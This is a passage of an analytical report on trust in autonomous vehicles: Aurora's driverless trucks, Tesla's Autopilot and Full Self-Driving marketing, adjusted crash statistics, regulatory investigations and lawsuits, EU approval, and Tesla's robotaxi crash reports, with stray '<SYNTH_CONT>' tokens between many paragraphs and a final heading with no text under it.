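Aurora's disclosures showed investors that the company was making progress but running late. They also gave the company a public standard that would have been embarrassing to drop. They did not let outsiders check whether the trucks were ready. Other drivers on the highway had no part in the decision to launch, and their comfort with driverless trucks is a separate question.

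Carriers have since placed orders with Aurora. Hirschbach has agreed to buy 500 trucks equipped with Aurora's system, Paxton reported, and by February 2026 Aurora had committed its capacity through the third quarter. Orders are better evidence of trust than survey answers, but carriers mostly care about on-time delivery and cost, and the Hirschbach deal depends on trucks that Aurora still has to deliver.

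Aurora unveiled its second-generation trucks on July 22, 2026, three weeks after the end of the quarter in which it had promised them. They use vehicles from another manufacturer, International, and Aurora intends to run them without an observer. In April it had 109 trucks fitted with beacons and expected to have more than 200 by the end of the year, according to Overdrive's *Autonomous trucking firms want warning-device waiver extension* (2026). Roush, which installs the equipment, aims to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by then (FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026)). In October, Aurora forecast that its revenue in 2027 would be 150% higher than in late 2026.

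California officials may be the first outsiders to examine Aurora's safety case rigorously. In August 2026 the state issued its first permits to test autonomous trucks, to Aurora and Kodiak (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). To deploy there, Aurora will have to submit its safety case to officials who can reject it. Days before the state issued the permits, the Teamsters union sued to have the rules for autonomous trucks repealed. If the union wins, the state will not review the safety case.

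## Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving: trust in a contested driver-assistance system

Aurora had to satisfy carriers and its own safety board before it ran trucks without a driver. Tesla has put its software into far more vehicles without making a similar case for its safety, because it leaves the customer responsible for the driving. Full Self-Driving had passed 1.48 million subscribers by July 2026, at $99 a month in the US, according to Nedelea's *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*. Subscribers who trust the system too little waste the fee, while those who trust it too much stop watching the road, which is still their job.

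### What the driver gets and what the driver must do

Autopilot, introduced in 2015, combines cruise control that maintains a distance from the car ahead with steering that keeps the car in its lane. Tesla intended the steering feature for divided highways but for years let drivers turn it on elsewhere. In January 2026 the company stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the US and Canada.

Full Self-Driving follows a route, changes lanes, obeys traffic lights, turns at junctions and parks. Tesla began selling it in October 2016, four years before the first customers could try it on city streets, and added "(Supervised)" to the name in 2024.

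Autopilot and Full Self-Driving are both Level 2 systems, and Tesla's manual and the car's screen tell the driver to keep supervising. A cabin camera checks where the driver is looking, the car sounds warnings, and repeated inattention temporarily locks the driver out of the system. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has at times undercut these instructions. Nearly every US state bans texting at the wheel, but when a user on X asked in December 2025 whether the latest version of Full Self-Driving let people text while it drove, Musk replied that it did, depending on the traffic.

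### Names and forecasts

In October 2016 Tesla announced that every car it was building had the hardware for full self-driving. It also published a video of a Tesla driving around Palo Alto, and wrote in the caption that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". A senior Tesla engineer, Ashok Elluswamy, later testified that the car had followed a route mapped in advance and that a test car had hit a fence during filming. In January 2025 Elon Musk conceded that owners who had bought Full Self-Driving for cars with an older computer would need the computer replaced.

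Musk has also attached dates to the technology for a decade.

| When | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla never staged the trip. An owner reported a supervised coast-to-coast drive without taking over around New Year 2026 |
| April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | None in 2020. A small service began in Austin in 2025 |
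| July 2020 | The basic functions of Level 5, driving anywhere, complete that year | Full Self-Driving was still Level 2 in late 2026 |
| December 2026 | Approval in the EU and China that month | The EU vote was due on December 15, and Tesla had begun a rollout to some cars in China |

Musk's forecasts were easy to check, so people were nearly certain to notice when he missed a date. The missed dates did him little harm, because customers and investors mostly stayed. When buyers sued, Tesla's lawyers argued in 2022 that "mere failure to realize a long-term, aspirational goal is not fraud". That argument is fair for a single missed target but weaker for ten years of missed targets, set while Tesla was charging for the product. In August 2025 a federal judge, Rita Lin, allowed Californian buyers to sue as a group.

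### What people think the car can do

The best-known evidence about the name "Autopilot" dates from 2019, when the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety asked about 2,000 drivers what they thought was safe with five Level 2 systems, giving the product names but not the carmakers. For "Autopilot", 48% said it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other name. Six percent thought it would be safe to nap while using "Autopilot", compared with 3% for the others.

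Most of those people had never used the systems, so the survey mainly measured what a word suggested to people without that experience. One of its questions is also out of date, because the version of Full Self-Driving that European regulators have approved lets drivers take their hands off the wheel as long as they can grab it immediately.

In a 2022 Insurance Institute for Highway Safety survey of about 600 regular users of driver-assistance systems, 42% of Autopilot users said they were comfortable treating the car as self-driving, compared with 53% for General Motors' Super Cruise and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The systems' names can't fully explain these differences, because "Super Cruise" suggests only cruise control. Super Cruise already let users drive hands-free on mapped highways, which may have influenced them more than the name did.

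After 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep, a US congressman asked NHTSA in September 2026 whether Tesla's driver monitoring works (Popa, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, 2026). These cases, among more than a million users, don't show how common the problem is, but they suggest that the monitoring can miss a sleeping driver, the most important lapse to detect.

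### The figures of November 2025

Tesla had published quarterly crash figures for years, mostly about Autopilot on highways. In October 2025 an interviewer asked Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, which companies were making roads safer. She said she didn't know, "because they're not telling us what's happening with their fleets", but did not name Tesla. Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet* describes a new section that Tesla added to its website a few weeks later.

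Tesla improved its safety reporting by separating Full Self-Driving from Autopilot, defining its terms and promising quarterly updates based on the latest 12 months. It counted a collision as major if it fired an airbag or another restraint that can't be reset. With Full Self-Driving on, Tesla reported one major collision every 5 million miles, compared with one every 699,000 miles for the average US driver, and one minor collision every 1.5 million miles, compared with one every 229,000. Tesla declined to publish injury figures, saying that it does not verify the outcome of each crash and that airbags are a reliable proxy for severity.

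That proxy misses some of the people hit by cars, because airbags often don't deploy when a car hits a pedestrian. In June 2026, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) noted that Tesla had settled a case brought by the daughter of a woman who died after being hit in 2023 by a Tesla in Full Self-Driving mode.

### One ratio, step by step

By Tesla's numbers, a driver using Full Self-Driving has one minor collision every 1.5 million miles, compared with one every 229,000 miles for the average American, which is 85% fewer per mile.

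The first adjustment is for road type, because drivers like to switch on assistance on freeways, where crashes are rarer. Suppose the average driver has 5.6 crashes per million miles on ordinary streets and 2 on freeways, and does a third of their driving on freeways. Their overall rate would be 4.4, close to Tesla's benchmark. If Tesla owners did 60% of their Full Self-Driving miles on freeways, the right benchmark would be 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5.6 = 3.44, and the ratio of the benchmark to the Full Self-Driving crash rate would fall to 5.2.

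In a 2023 paper, Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, examined Tesla's earlier Autopilot figures and found that Autopilot's 43% advantage over Teslas driven with only basic assistance shrank to 10% once he allowed for freeway driving. Villpress also gives a second set of Tesla figures without explaining it, with a minor collision every 986,000 miles against every 178,000 for all drivers, a ratio of 5.5. Both groups crash more often in that set, as they would on city streets.

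The average American car is nearly 13 years old, while most Teslas are much newer and brake automatically in an emergency. The Swiss Re claims study can be used to roughly estimate the effect of this difference. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims than human drivers overall and 86% fewer than drivers of recent cars, which implies that drivers of recent cars made about 14% fewer claims than drivers overall. Applying the same reduction lowers the benchmark to 2.95.

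The definition of a crash is harder to settle. Tesla's benchmark of 4.37 crashed vehicles per million miles is a third higher than the 3.3 in US police records for 2022. It may include an allowance for crashes nobody reports, as Waymo's does. That allowance is fair only if Tesla's own count includes similarly minor crashes. Tesla's cars report collisions automatically, so its count may well include more crashes than police records would, but it would omit impacts too gentle to trigger the car's recorder.

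| Benchmark for comparison | Human crashes per million miles | Ratio in Tesla's favor |
|---|---|---|
| As Tesla published it | 4.37 | 6.6 |
| If 60% of the miles were on freeways | 3.44 | 5.2 |
| And the human drivers had recent cars | 2.95 | 4.4 |
| And only police-reported crashes counted | 2.23 | 3.3 |

These adjustments are rough, and the 60% is a guess, since Tesla does not give the mix of roads behind its headline ratio. An advantage remains after the adjustments, but it is unclear what accounts for it.

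A person supervised all of those miles, so if the software heads for a parked van and the driver brakes in time, Tesla records more miles without a collision. The effect can be large. By Waymo's figures for Phoenix in 2019 and 2020, its safety drivers prevented 29 incidents while 18 occurred. If Tesla's owners prevented collisions in the same proportion, the software alone would crash 2.6 times as often as the published rate, and the ratio of 3.3 would drop to about 1.3. Nobody outside Tesla knows the true proportion.

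Tesla counts a collision if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, so it can't blame the crash on a driver who grabs the wheel at the last moment. The federal reporting order uses 30 seconds. A crash eight seconds after a driver takes over in a bad situation would appear in the federal reports, if it were serious enough, but not in Tesla's crash rate.

None of this shows that Full Self-Driving makes driving more dangerous. The useful comparison for a buyer is between similar drivers in similar Teslas on the same roads, with the system on and off, and Tesla is best placed to make it.

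### The senators' demand

Musk and other executives have gone further than the website, claiming that the system is up to ten times safer than a human driver. Reuters reported in May 2026 that Tesla reached this figure by comparing its own airbag crashes with all US crashes, including minor ones in which no airbag fired. Reuters also criticized Tesla's comparison with older cars. In June, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated the claims or requested the supporting data, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*. They also urged the agency to tighten its reporting rules.

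The mismatch is a more serious problem than any of the adjustments above because the two figures measure different things. The November 2025 figures at least compare major collisions with major collisions, so the executives could have quoted Tesla's own website and still had a favorable number.

### What Tesla leaves out of federal crash reports

Tesla claims confidentiality for all three fields that NHTSA lets a company withhold: the written narrative, the software version and whether the car was inside its operating domain. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, counted nearly 4,000 Tesla reports, about 85% of all driver-assistance reports, and found that Tesla blacked out 99.9% of the narratives. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of theirs.

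Tesla says the withheld fields contain confidential business information. In The Washington Post's lawsuit against NHTSA for the data, Tesla argued in 2025 that rivals could use it to judge how well each version of its hardware and software performed. This makes some sense for the software version, but it is a poor reason to withhold a description of a crash, such as a car turning left across a motorcycle's path, especially when competitors publish their descriptions.

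Tesla's large share of the reports does not by itself show that its systems are less safe, because its owners probably drive more miles with assistance than anyone else's, as Lambert acknowledges, and its cars transmit crash data that other makers may never receive. The monthly total rose from 135 in March 2026 to a record 236 in July, but without mileage for those months, outsiders cannot tell whether the rate per mile also rose.

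Lambert has been matching the fields Tesla leaves visible in its crash reports, such as the town, time and model, to local news. In *Tesla's record month* (2026), Lambert identified four fatal crashes from July whose reports Tesla had marked "Verified Engaged". In one of them, a Model 3 in Maryland turned left in front of a motorcycle, and three people died. Local coverage had not connected any of the four to driver assistance. By November, Hill and Parkinson had reported three more matches in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026).

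A driver-assistance system can be engaged during a crash without having caused it, and the driver may have overridden it. Tesla's redactions keep readers from finding out what happened, so readers can't clear the software even when it was not at fault.

### Tesla's defense

In July 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but does not regulate carmakers, confirmed that a driver had overridden Full Self-Driving before a fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). Tesla's supporters have long complained that early headlines blame the software for drivers' mistakes, and in this case they were right.

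Tesla mainly argues that it repeatedly tells drivers they must supervise, and that a driver who ignores the manual, the screen, the alarms and the word "Supervised" is to blame. Defenders of the older name, Autopilot, add that an aircraft's autopilot doesn't relieve the pilot either, though pilots, unlike Tesla's customers, train for years to work with one.

Supporters also argue that the record that matters to buyers is that of the software and driver together, because they are buying software that a human supervises. This is correct, provided that nobody uses the record to argue that the car can drive alone. The argument also depends on drivers staying alert, which gets harder as the software improves and needs them less often.

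In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated the safeguards on 14 partial automation systems. It rated 11 of them poor, including those from Tesla and several other carmakers.

Musk's broadest claim, made on X, is that holding up the system in France "will result in deaths". This would follow if the system had been shown to save lives in Europe, but that was in dispute.

### The recall and the federal investigations

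NHTSA began examining Autopilot in 2021 after Teslas hit stationary emergency vehicles. In 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars whose Full Self-Driving software could make them roll through stop signs. That December it recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all it had sold in the US, because the steering feature's checks on the driver might not prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but sent out a software update with more prominent alerts and lockouts for inattentive drivers.

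When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse had apparently played a part. It described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. The agency thus treated drivers' overtrust as a defect in the product. Because crashes had continued, it then opened a second inquiry into whether the update had worked.

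Two investigations concern Full Self-Driving itself. NHTSA opened the first in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. That investigation covered 2.4 million cars, and NHTSA moved it to a more advanced stage in March 2026.

The second investigation opened on October 9, 2025 and covers 2.88 million cars. The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations with the system on, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to the Xinhua report carried in Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six cases the car ran a red light and hit another vehicle. Some owners complained that Tesla had neither fixed the problem nor admitted it.

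The agency is also looking at railway crossings. In August 2026, a driver using version 14.3.7 reported that the car failed to stop at an active crossing and nearly drove into a train (Lambert, *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, 2026).

The October 2025 case began as a preliminary evaluation, the first step towards a possible recall. Nearly eleven months later, the headline of Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) still described the 2.88 million cars as under investigation. Tesla can keep selling the system in the meantime, so buyers cannot infer from its availability whether NHTSA trusts it.

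### California's case over the names

The California DMV accused Tesla in July 2022 of misleading buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla replied that the department had known about the names for years without objecting and had ignored the accompanying disclaimers.

In December 2025, the California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving was deceptive. The judge had recommended suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The department held off and gave the company time to change its wording. Tesla responded that no customer had come forward to complain.

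Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend the company's licenses. Tesla then sued to overturn the DMV's finding and still denies that it misled anyone. The DMV got Tesla to drop the name by threatening its sales in its biggest US market, after three and a half years of argument had failed.

### The Florida verdict

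On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through the end of a road at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee told the jury, "I trusted the technology too much."

On August 1, 2025, the federal jury in Miami found McGee two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third. It awarded $129 million in compensation, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla argued that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and that no car of 2019 or since would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let Autopilot run on a road it wasn't designed for and had encouraged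 drivers to expect too much of it.

Much of the trial concerned a record of the crash that the car had sent to Tesla within minutes. For years the company told the plaintiffs that it could not find the data. They hired a specialist, who recovered traces from the car's computer showing that the upload had taken place, and Tesla then located the file on its servers. Its lawyers told the court that they had not known it was there and denied hiding anything. The jurors did not have to decide whether Tesla had lied, but they heard that outsiders had to break into a wrecked car's memory to get a record the company already held. This probably hurt Tesla more than the data itself.

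In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had already said that it would appeal.

### Europe: tests before sale

European authorities must approve a system before anyone can sell it. Tesla applied through RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. In late 2025, Tesla announced that approval would come in February 2026 and invited its followers to thank the regulator, but RDW had not yet decided whether it could approve the system, according to Heise's *Tesla FSD in the EU*. RDW later had to respond to another date that Tesla had published.

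RDW approved the system for the Netherlands on April 10, 2026, under a European procedure for technology that existing rules don't fully cover. It emphasized that a car with the system "is not self-driving" and that the driver stays responsible. It also warned that the American and European versions are not comparable, so Tesla's US crash figures are weak evidence about the safety of the cars it sells in Europe. Soon afterwards, a Tesla manager seeking approval from Swedish officials still gave them an estimate of 32,000 lives saved. Carscoops reported that the estimate was based on US data and assumed that every vehicle was replaced with a Tesla using the system.

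RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* lists more than 1,000 test runs by RDW over 3,000 hours and an independent review of Tesla's statistics. RDW's specialists compared Teslas using the system in Europe with recent Teslas without it, which controls for vehicle age. But The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters investigation, reports that Tesla engineers drove the cars with the system, while ordinary owners drove the others.

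Seven traffic researchers told Reuters that the test mileage was too small to compare crash rates. RDW's figure of 1.8 million kilometers (about 1.1 million miles) supports their view, because by Tesla's own benchmark the average American driver would have fewer than two major collisions over that distance. Tesla used hard braking, horn use and turn signals as substitutes for crash rates, and conceded in its fine print that the results were not "causal estimates".

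In June RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Dutch cars had since driven 24 million kilometers "without any relevant incidents". If the software drove all of that distance, Tesla's US collision rates would predict about three major collisions and ten minor ones. Either the European version did much better than the American one, or "relevant", which RDW did not define, excludes many incidents. The agency's wording had also become more cautious, from calling the system safer than other driver assistance in April to calling it "at least as safe" in June.

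Emails obtained by Reuters somewhat weaken the case that RDW is independent. Tesla pressed the agency to scale back its review, as Lambert reported in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (2026), and disputed a €365,000 bill. The News International reports that RDW offered to reduce the depth of the work. RDW maintains that it treats every manufacturer objectively, and it has made Tesla report monthly instead of yearly.

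Other governments were harder to persuade. EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels* reports that Nordic officials questioned the system's speeding, its handling of winter roads and its name at a meeting of the EU's vehicle committee on May 5. The committee did not vote. Tesla owners wrote to ministers in several countries, and Norway's road authority replied that it doesn't approve systems on the basis of popularity.

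Tesla made concessions in the autumn, agreeing with Germany's transport ministry to rename the product Tesla Assisted Driving and to limit speeding to 10% over the posted limit, down from 50%. RDW approved the 10% margin in early November, according to Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026). The margin now resets to zero each time the car starts, and drivers must hold the wheel above 130 km/h, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*. France, which had opposed the earlier version, announced on December 4 that it would vote in favor, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). It asked for closer monitoring of the rollout on French roads.

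Tesla needed these governments' votes, and in a few months they got changes to the system's name, speed and driver monitoring that years of criticism in the US had not produced. The system they are now considering also fits its description better. Safety campaigners still object. ETSC worries that drivers will rely on the system too much, and points out in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that approval would oblige the European Commission to start rewriting the general rules for driver assistance after a debate held in private.

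The EU committee may vote on Tesla's assisted-driving system on December 15, 2026. Approval requires the support of 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. Twelve countries with about 28.7% of the population have approved the system nationally, according to *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026). Adding Germany and France would bring the total to 14 countries and roughly 62% of the population, so Tesla would still need at least one more country even if all 14 voted yes. If the proposal fails, the national approvals, including the Dutch one, lapse after six months.

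## Tesla's driverless taxis: does a reputation carry over?

When Full Self-Driving (Supervised) makes a mistake, Tesla can say that the customer agreed to watch the road. No customer has that job in its robotaxis, so Tesla has to persuade riders and officials that the software is safe enough with only Tesla's own staff to help. Tesla started the service after a decade of missed target dates, with open federal investigations and well over a million paying subscribers. Any of these could have affected how officials treated the new service.

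### From a dozen cars to the Cybercab

Tesla opened a limited service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a safety monitor in each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). It began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026, and expanded to very small areas of Dallas and Houston in April. In June a tracking site counted about 16 active cars in Austin, seven in Dallas and three in Houston, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). Tesla added Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists all six cities as running without supervision. It also lists the San Francisco Bay Area, where a driver still sits at the wheel.

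On September 3, 2026, Tesla began carrying paying riders in Austin in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. If one gets stuck, a rider or police officer has no controls to move it. In November, driverless Cybercabs were still running only in Austin (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Elsewhere, Tesla was testing Cybercabs with human drivers and temporary steering wheels, including about two dozen around Detroit.

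Tesla's update lists the cities but not the number of cars. NHTSA estimated 1,000 Cybercabs in September and 1,000 robotaxis across both models in October. Both figures look like round guesses, and they include far more cars than were carrying riders.

The mileage is also uncertain. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, puts the driverless total at nearly 2 million miles through September. Tesla's figure in late July was 380,000, so the total would have had to grow fivefold in ten weeks. Elon Musk has told investors that robotaxi mileage is growing by more than 10% a week, but 10% weekly growth would have brought the total to only about one million.

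### "Zero notable incidents"

On Tesla's July 22 earnings call, the company's head of AI told investors that its unsupervised robotaxi fleet had driven 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents", according to Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*.

"Notable" has no fixed meaning in federal crash reporting. By then, Tesla had reported that a car in Dallas drove into a metal chain across a parking lot entrance, and that one of its remote staff steered a car in Houston into a tree stump. Nobody was hurt in either crash, so the claim is defensible if "notable" means someone was injured.

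Even so, it is weak evidence. By Waymo's benchmark for Austin, human drivers have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, or about 1.2 over 380,000 miles. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have a 29% chance of no injury crashes over that distance.

### What the crash reports contain

For most of the service's first year, outsiders could not read Tesla's descriptions of its crashes. Noah Washington of Torque News, a car news site, found that all 18 of Tesla's reports on automated driving had the same redaction text in place of the description. Waymo had filed 697 reports with full explanations, and Zoox had filed 32 in similar detail. Tesla withheld the descriptions on the grounds that rivals could learn from them.

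In May 2026 Tesla refiled the reports with the narratives included. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* summarizes each one. The crashes happened in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026, all with a monitor aboard, and they can be sorted by what happened:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user hit a Tesla that had stopped or was creeping forward | 7 |
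| A dog or a reversing car moved into a Tesla's path | 2 |
| The Tesla touched a fixed object or parked vehicle while the software was driving | 6 |
| A remote operator drove the Tesla into a fixed object | 2 |

Electrek concluded that most of the crashes were not the software's fault. The narratives support this in 11 of the 17, though Tesla staff were driving in two of those 11. Tesla had damaged its own reputation by redacting descriptions that mostly helped it, because the redactions could wrongly be taken as a sign of a terrible record.

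NHTSA is investigating customers' Teslas for running red lights. The robotaxis use a modified version of the same software, but none of the 17 crashes involved a robotaxi running a red light. This doesn't settle whether the robotaxis share the fault, because they had driven too few miles and had monitors aboard.

Later reports also include short narratives, although Tesla still withholds nearly all the narratives in its driver-assistance reports. In September, a robotaxi carrying two riders in Dallas drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph, and one rider alleged that they had sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces the description, which does not indicate whether the software detected the pothole or slowed for it.

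Waymo's narratives are often longer than 200 words, according to Washington, and include the weather and whether passengers wore seat belts. In one about a lane change, Waymo wrote that its system "detected the approaching vehicle decelerating". The two crashes were of different kinds, but only Waymo's description lets a reader consider whether the car responded sensibly to what it detected.

Even a short narrative can help readers spot an error. In June an SUV reversed into a Tesla in an Austin parking lot. Tesla wrote in the narrative that its car had come to a stop, but listed the car as "Backing" in the coded part of the same report. Outsiders could not have noticed the contradiction while the narratives were secret.

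### Staff who drive from elsewhere

The narratives also show that Tesla's remote staff sometimes drive the cars. In July 2025 a robotaxi stopped at the side of a street and did not continue, so the monitor asked for support. A remote operator took control, turned left, mounted a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph, and someone suffered a minor injury. In January 2026 another operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. The Houston crash with the tree stump, at 2 mph, followed in May. Motorhead counted five such crashes by November, three of them after Tesla began removing the monitors.

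Tesla had told regulators that remote operators may drive at under 10 mph to reposition or recover a vehicle, according to SelfDrivingCars360's *Tesla robotaxis tied to two collisions*. Waymo's remote staff give advice that the software can reject. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Ed Markey, Waymo wrote that it had never used remote driving. Its closest equivalent lets trained staff prompt a stuck car to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles, and Waymo says it has used this feature only in training. Motorhead found no crashes during remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.

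Companies file crash reports only after crashes, so every remote takeover in Tesla's reports ended in a collision, as Electrek and Loynds both point out. Five crashes would be alarming in 50 takeovers but not in 50,000, and Tesla does not publish the number of takeovers.

The coded data are misleading too. Tesla marked the automated system as engaged in all five crashes, probably to follow the federal 30-second rule, and in two of them it did not record a remote operator in the field meant for that. A researcher who relied on the coded fields would blame the software for collisions that a person caused.

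Remote staff matter more for the Cybercab, which nobody inside can drive. NHTSA's data showed eight Cybercab crashes by mid-November. Four involved driverless cars in Austin. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish news report, says these happened at no more than about 5 mph. The other four involved test drivers, in Austin, Utah, Florida and Philadelphia, and one of those was a 53 mph collision with a car.

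Accounts of the injuries differ. Loynds describes a 5 mph crash in Austin that sent someone to hospital, while Webtekno says both injury crashes happened on faster trips with test drivers. Motorhead counts only one injury crash among all Tesla's driverless trips, apparently the one involving a pothole in Dallas, which supports Webtekno's account.

### A rough crash rate

Motorhead counts 24 driverless crashes through September: three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. Another 19 happened with a monitor aboard. A crash rate also needs miles, and the answer depends on which mileage is right:

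| Fleet | Crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles | Range from chance alone (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, to January 2026 | 14 | 800,000 (paid miles only) | 18 | 10 to 29 |
| Without monitors, to September 2026 | 24 | 2 million | 12 | 8 to 18 |
| Without monitors, if mileage grew 10% a week | 24 | 1 million | 24 | 15 to 36 |

Tesla's July mileage does not support Motorhead's argument that the robotaxis are getting worse, with crashes growing faster than miles. The driverless cars had about nine crashes in their first 380,000 miles, or 24 per million. They had 15 more by the end of September. If their total mileage had reached 2 million by then, the rate for those 15 crashes was about nine per million miles. If it had reached only one million, the rate stayed roughly the same.

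The best-known comparison with human drivers is based on the 14 crashes with monitors. TechRadar's *Tesla hails the arrival of its first Cybercab* reported that one crash every 57,000 miles is four times the minor-collision rate Tesla gives for the average American. Fortune (2026) added that the comparison looked even worse with NHTSA's figures. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* treated the result as a problem for the whole industry.

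The comparison is unfair to Tesla. Its crash count includes a pedicab clipping a stationary car's mirror and a 1 mph tap on a pole, incidents that human drivers rarely report. It also includes several crashes of cars with no passengers, while the mileage covers only paid trips.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety dealt with the same problem by counting only the robotaxi crashes that a reasonable person would report, about 22% of them. If the same share applied to Tesla's 24 driverless crashes, about five would count. Over 2 million miles, that is 2.6 crashes per million miles, with a range from 0.8 to 5.8. The range includes Waymo's rate in the Institute's study (1.28) and human drivers' rate (4.06), so we cannot tell from these data whether Tesla's cars crash more or less often than either.

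Tesla's best result is on injury crashes. Human drivers in Austin would have about 6.5 of them over 2 million miles, and Tesla's driverless cars had one. A fleet with the human drivers' injury crash rate would have only about a 1% chance of having one or none. If Tesla's cars actually drove one million miles, that chance rises to about 16%. The favorable result therefore depends on the mileage figure, which comes from one of Tesla's critics, who has little reason to exaggerate it.

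A comparison with Waymo is weaker still. Tesla, unlike Waymo, does not publish its miles by location. Its cars have driven mostly in small areas, did not run late at night in Austin for part of the period, and as of July had not used faster roads without a supervisor aboard. Tesla could allow a fair comparison by publishing its miles by city and month.

### The audit on launch day

NHTSA opened an audit of the Cybercab on the day the car began carrying paying riders. Tesla had certified that the car meets every federal safety standard, though some standards assume a brake pedal or mirrors, which the Cybercab lacks. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) explains that the agency will examine the data behind the certification and how much it relied on Tesla's judgment that some standards do not apply.

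Tesla had a commercial reason not to ask for an exemption. The law limits an exempted vehicle to 2,500 units a year, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), and Tesla's Texas factory can build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year.

Zoox had tried the same approach. In 2022 it certified its own vehicle, which has no manual controls, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The dispute lasted about two years before Zoox agreed to seek an exemption, which it received in July 2026.

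Tesla seems to expect a better outcome. Its engineering chief, Lars Moravy, told investors that Tesla had "a great relationship" with NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, and had been "open and honest" about its plans for the car. NHTSA is rewriting the standards that Tesla's design may not meet, but it said the existing ones "remain in force" until it finishes.

The audit concerns how Tesla certified the vehicle, so a finding in Tesla's favor would settle a legal question but give riders no new evidence that the software drives well.

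NHTSA is also considering a petition, received on September 23, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, both the Model Y and the Cybercab, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three social media videos as evidence, and no crashes or injuries. The agency opened the petition on October 9 to decide whether to grant it. Anyone can petition for an investigation, so opening the petition is an early step and not a finding that the cars speed.

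### California and Texas

In California, Tesla carries paying passengers under a charter-party carrier permit, the kind that limousine companies hold. The cars use Full Self-Driving (Supervised) with an employee at the wheel, so legally Tesla is running a car service with driver assistance. Tesla cannot offer paid driverless rides in the state, though Waymo and Zoox can.

Tesla would have to complete California's two stages of testing before it could get a deployment permit, and its rides under the limousine permit don't demonstrate that the system can drive alone. Its lack of driverless rides in the state therefore does not show that officials distrusted the company and turned it away. If Tesla does apply for a deployment permit, its reputation may matter more, because the state's DMV has already found its marketing deceptive.

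Texas did not require authorization when Tesla's Austin service began in June 2025. It has required one since May 2026, but grants it to any company that completes the application, so Tesla's reputation could do little to help or hurt the company with the state.

Tesla's cars can be on a city's streets before its taxi service is. In October, a Cybercab supervised by a human lost its entire driver's-side door panel in a Philadelphia crash. Lambert reported in *Tesla Cybercab loses its entire door panel in a Philadelphia crash* (2026) that the cause was unknown and that Tesla had no permit to run robotaxis there.

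### The company's record or a new kind of vehicle

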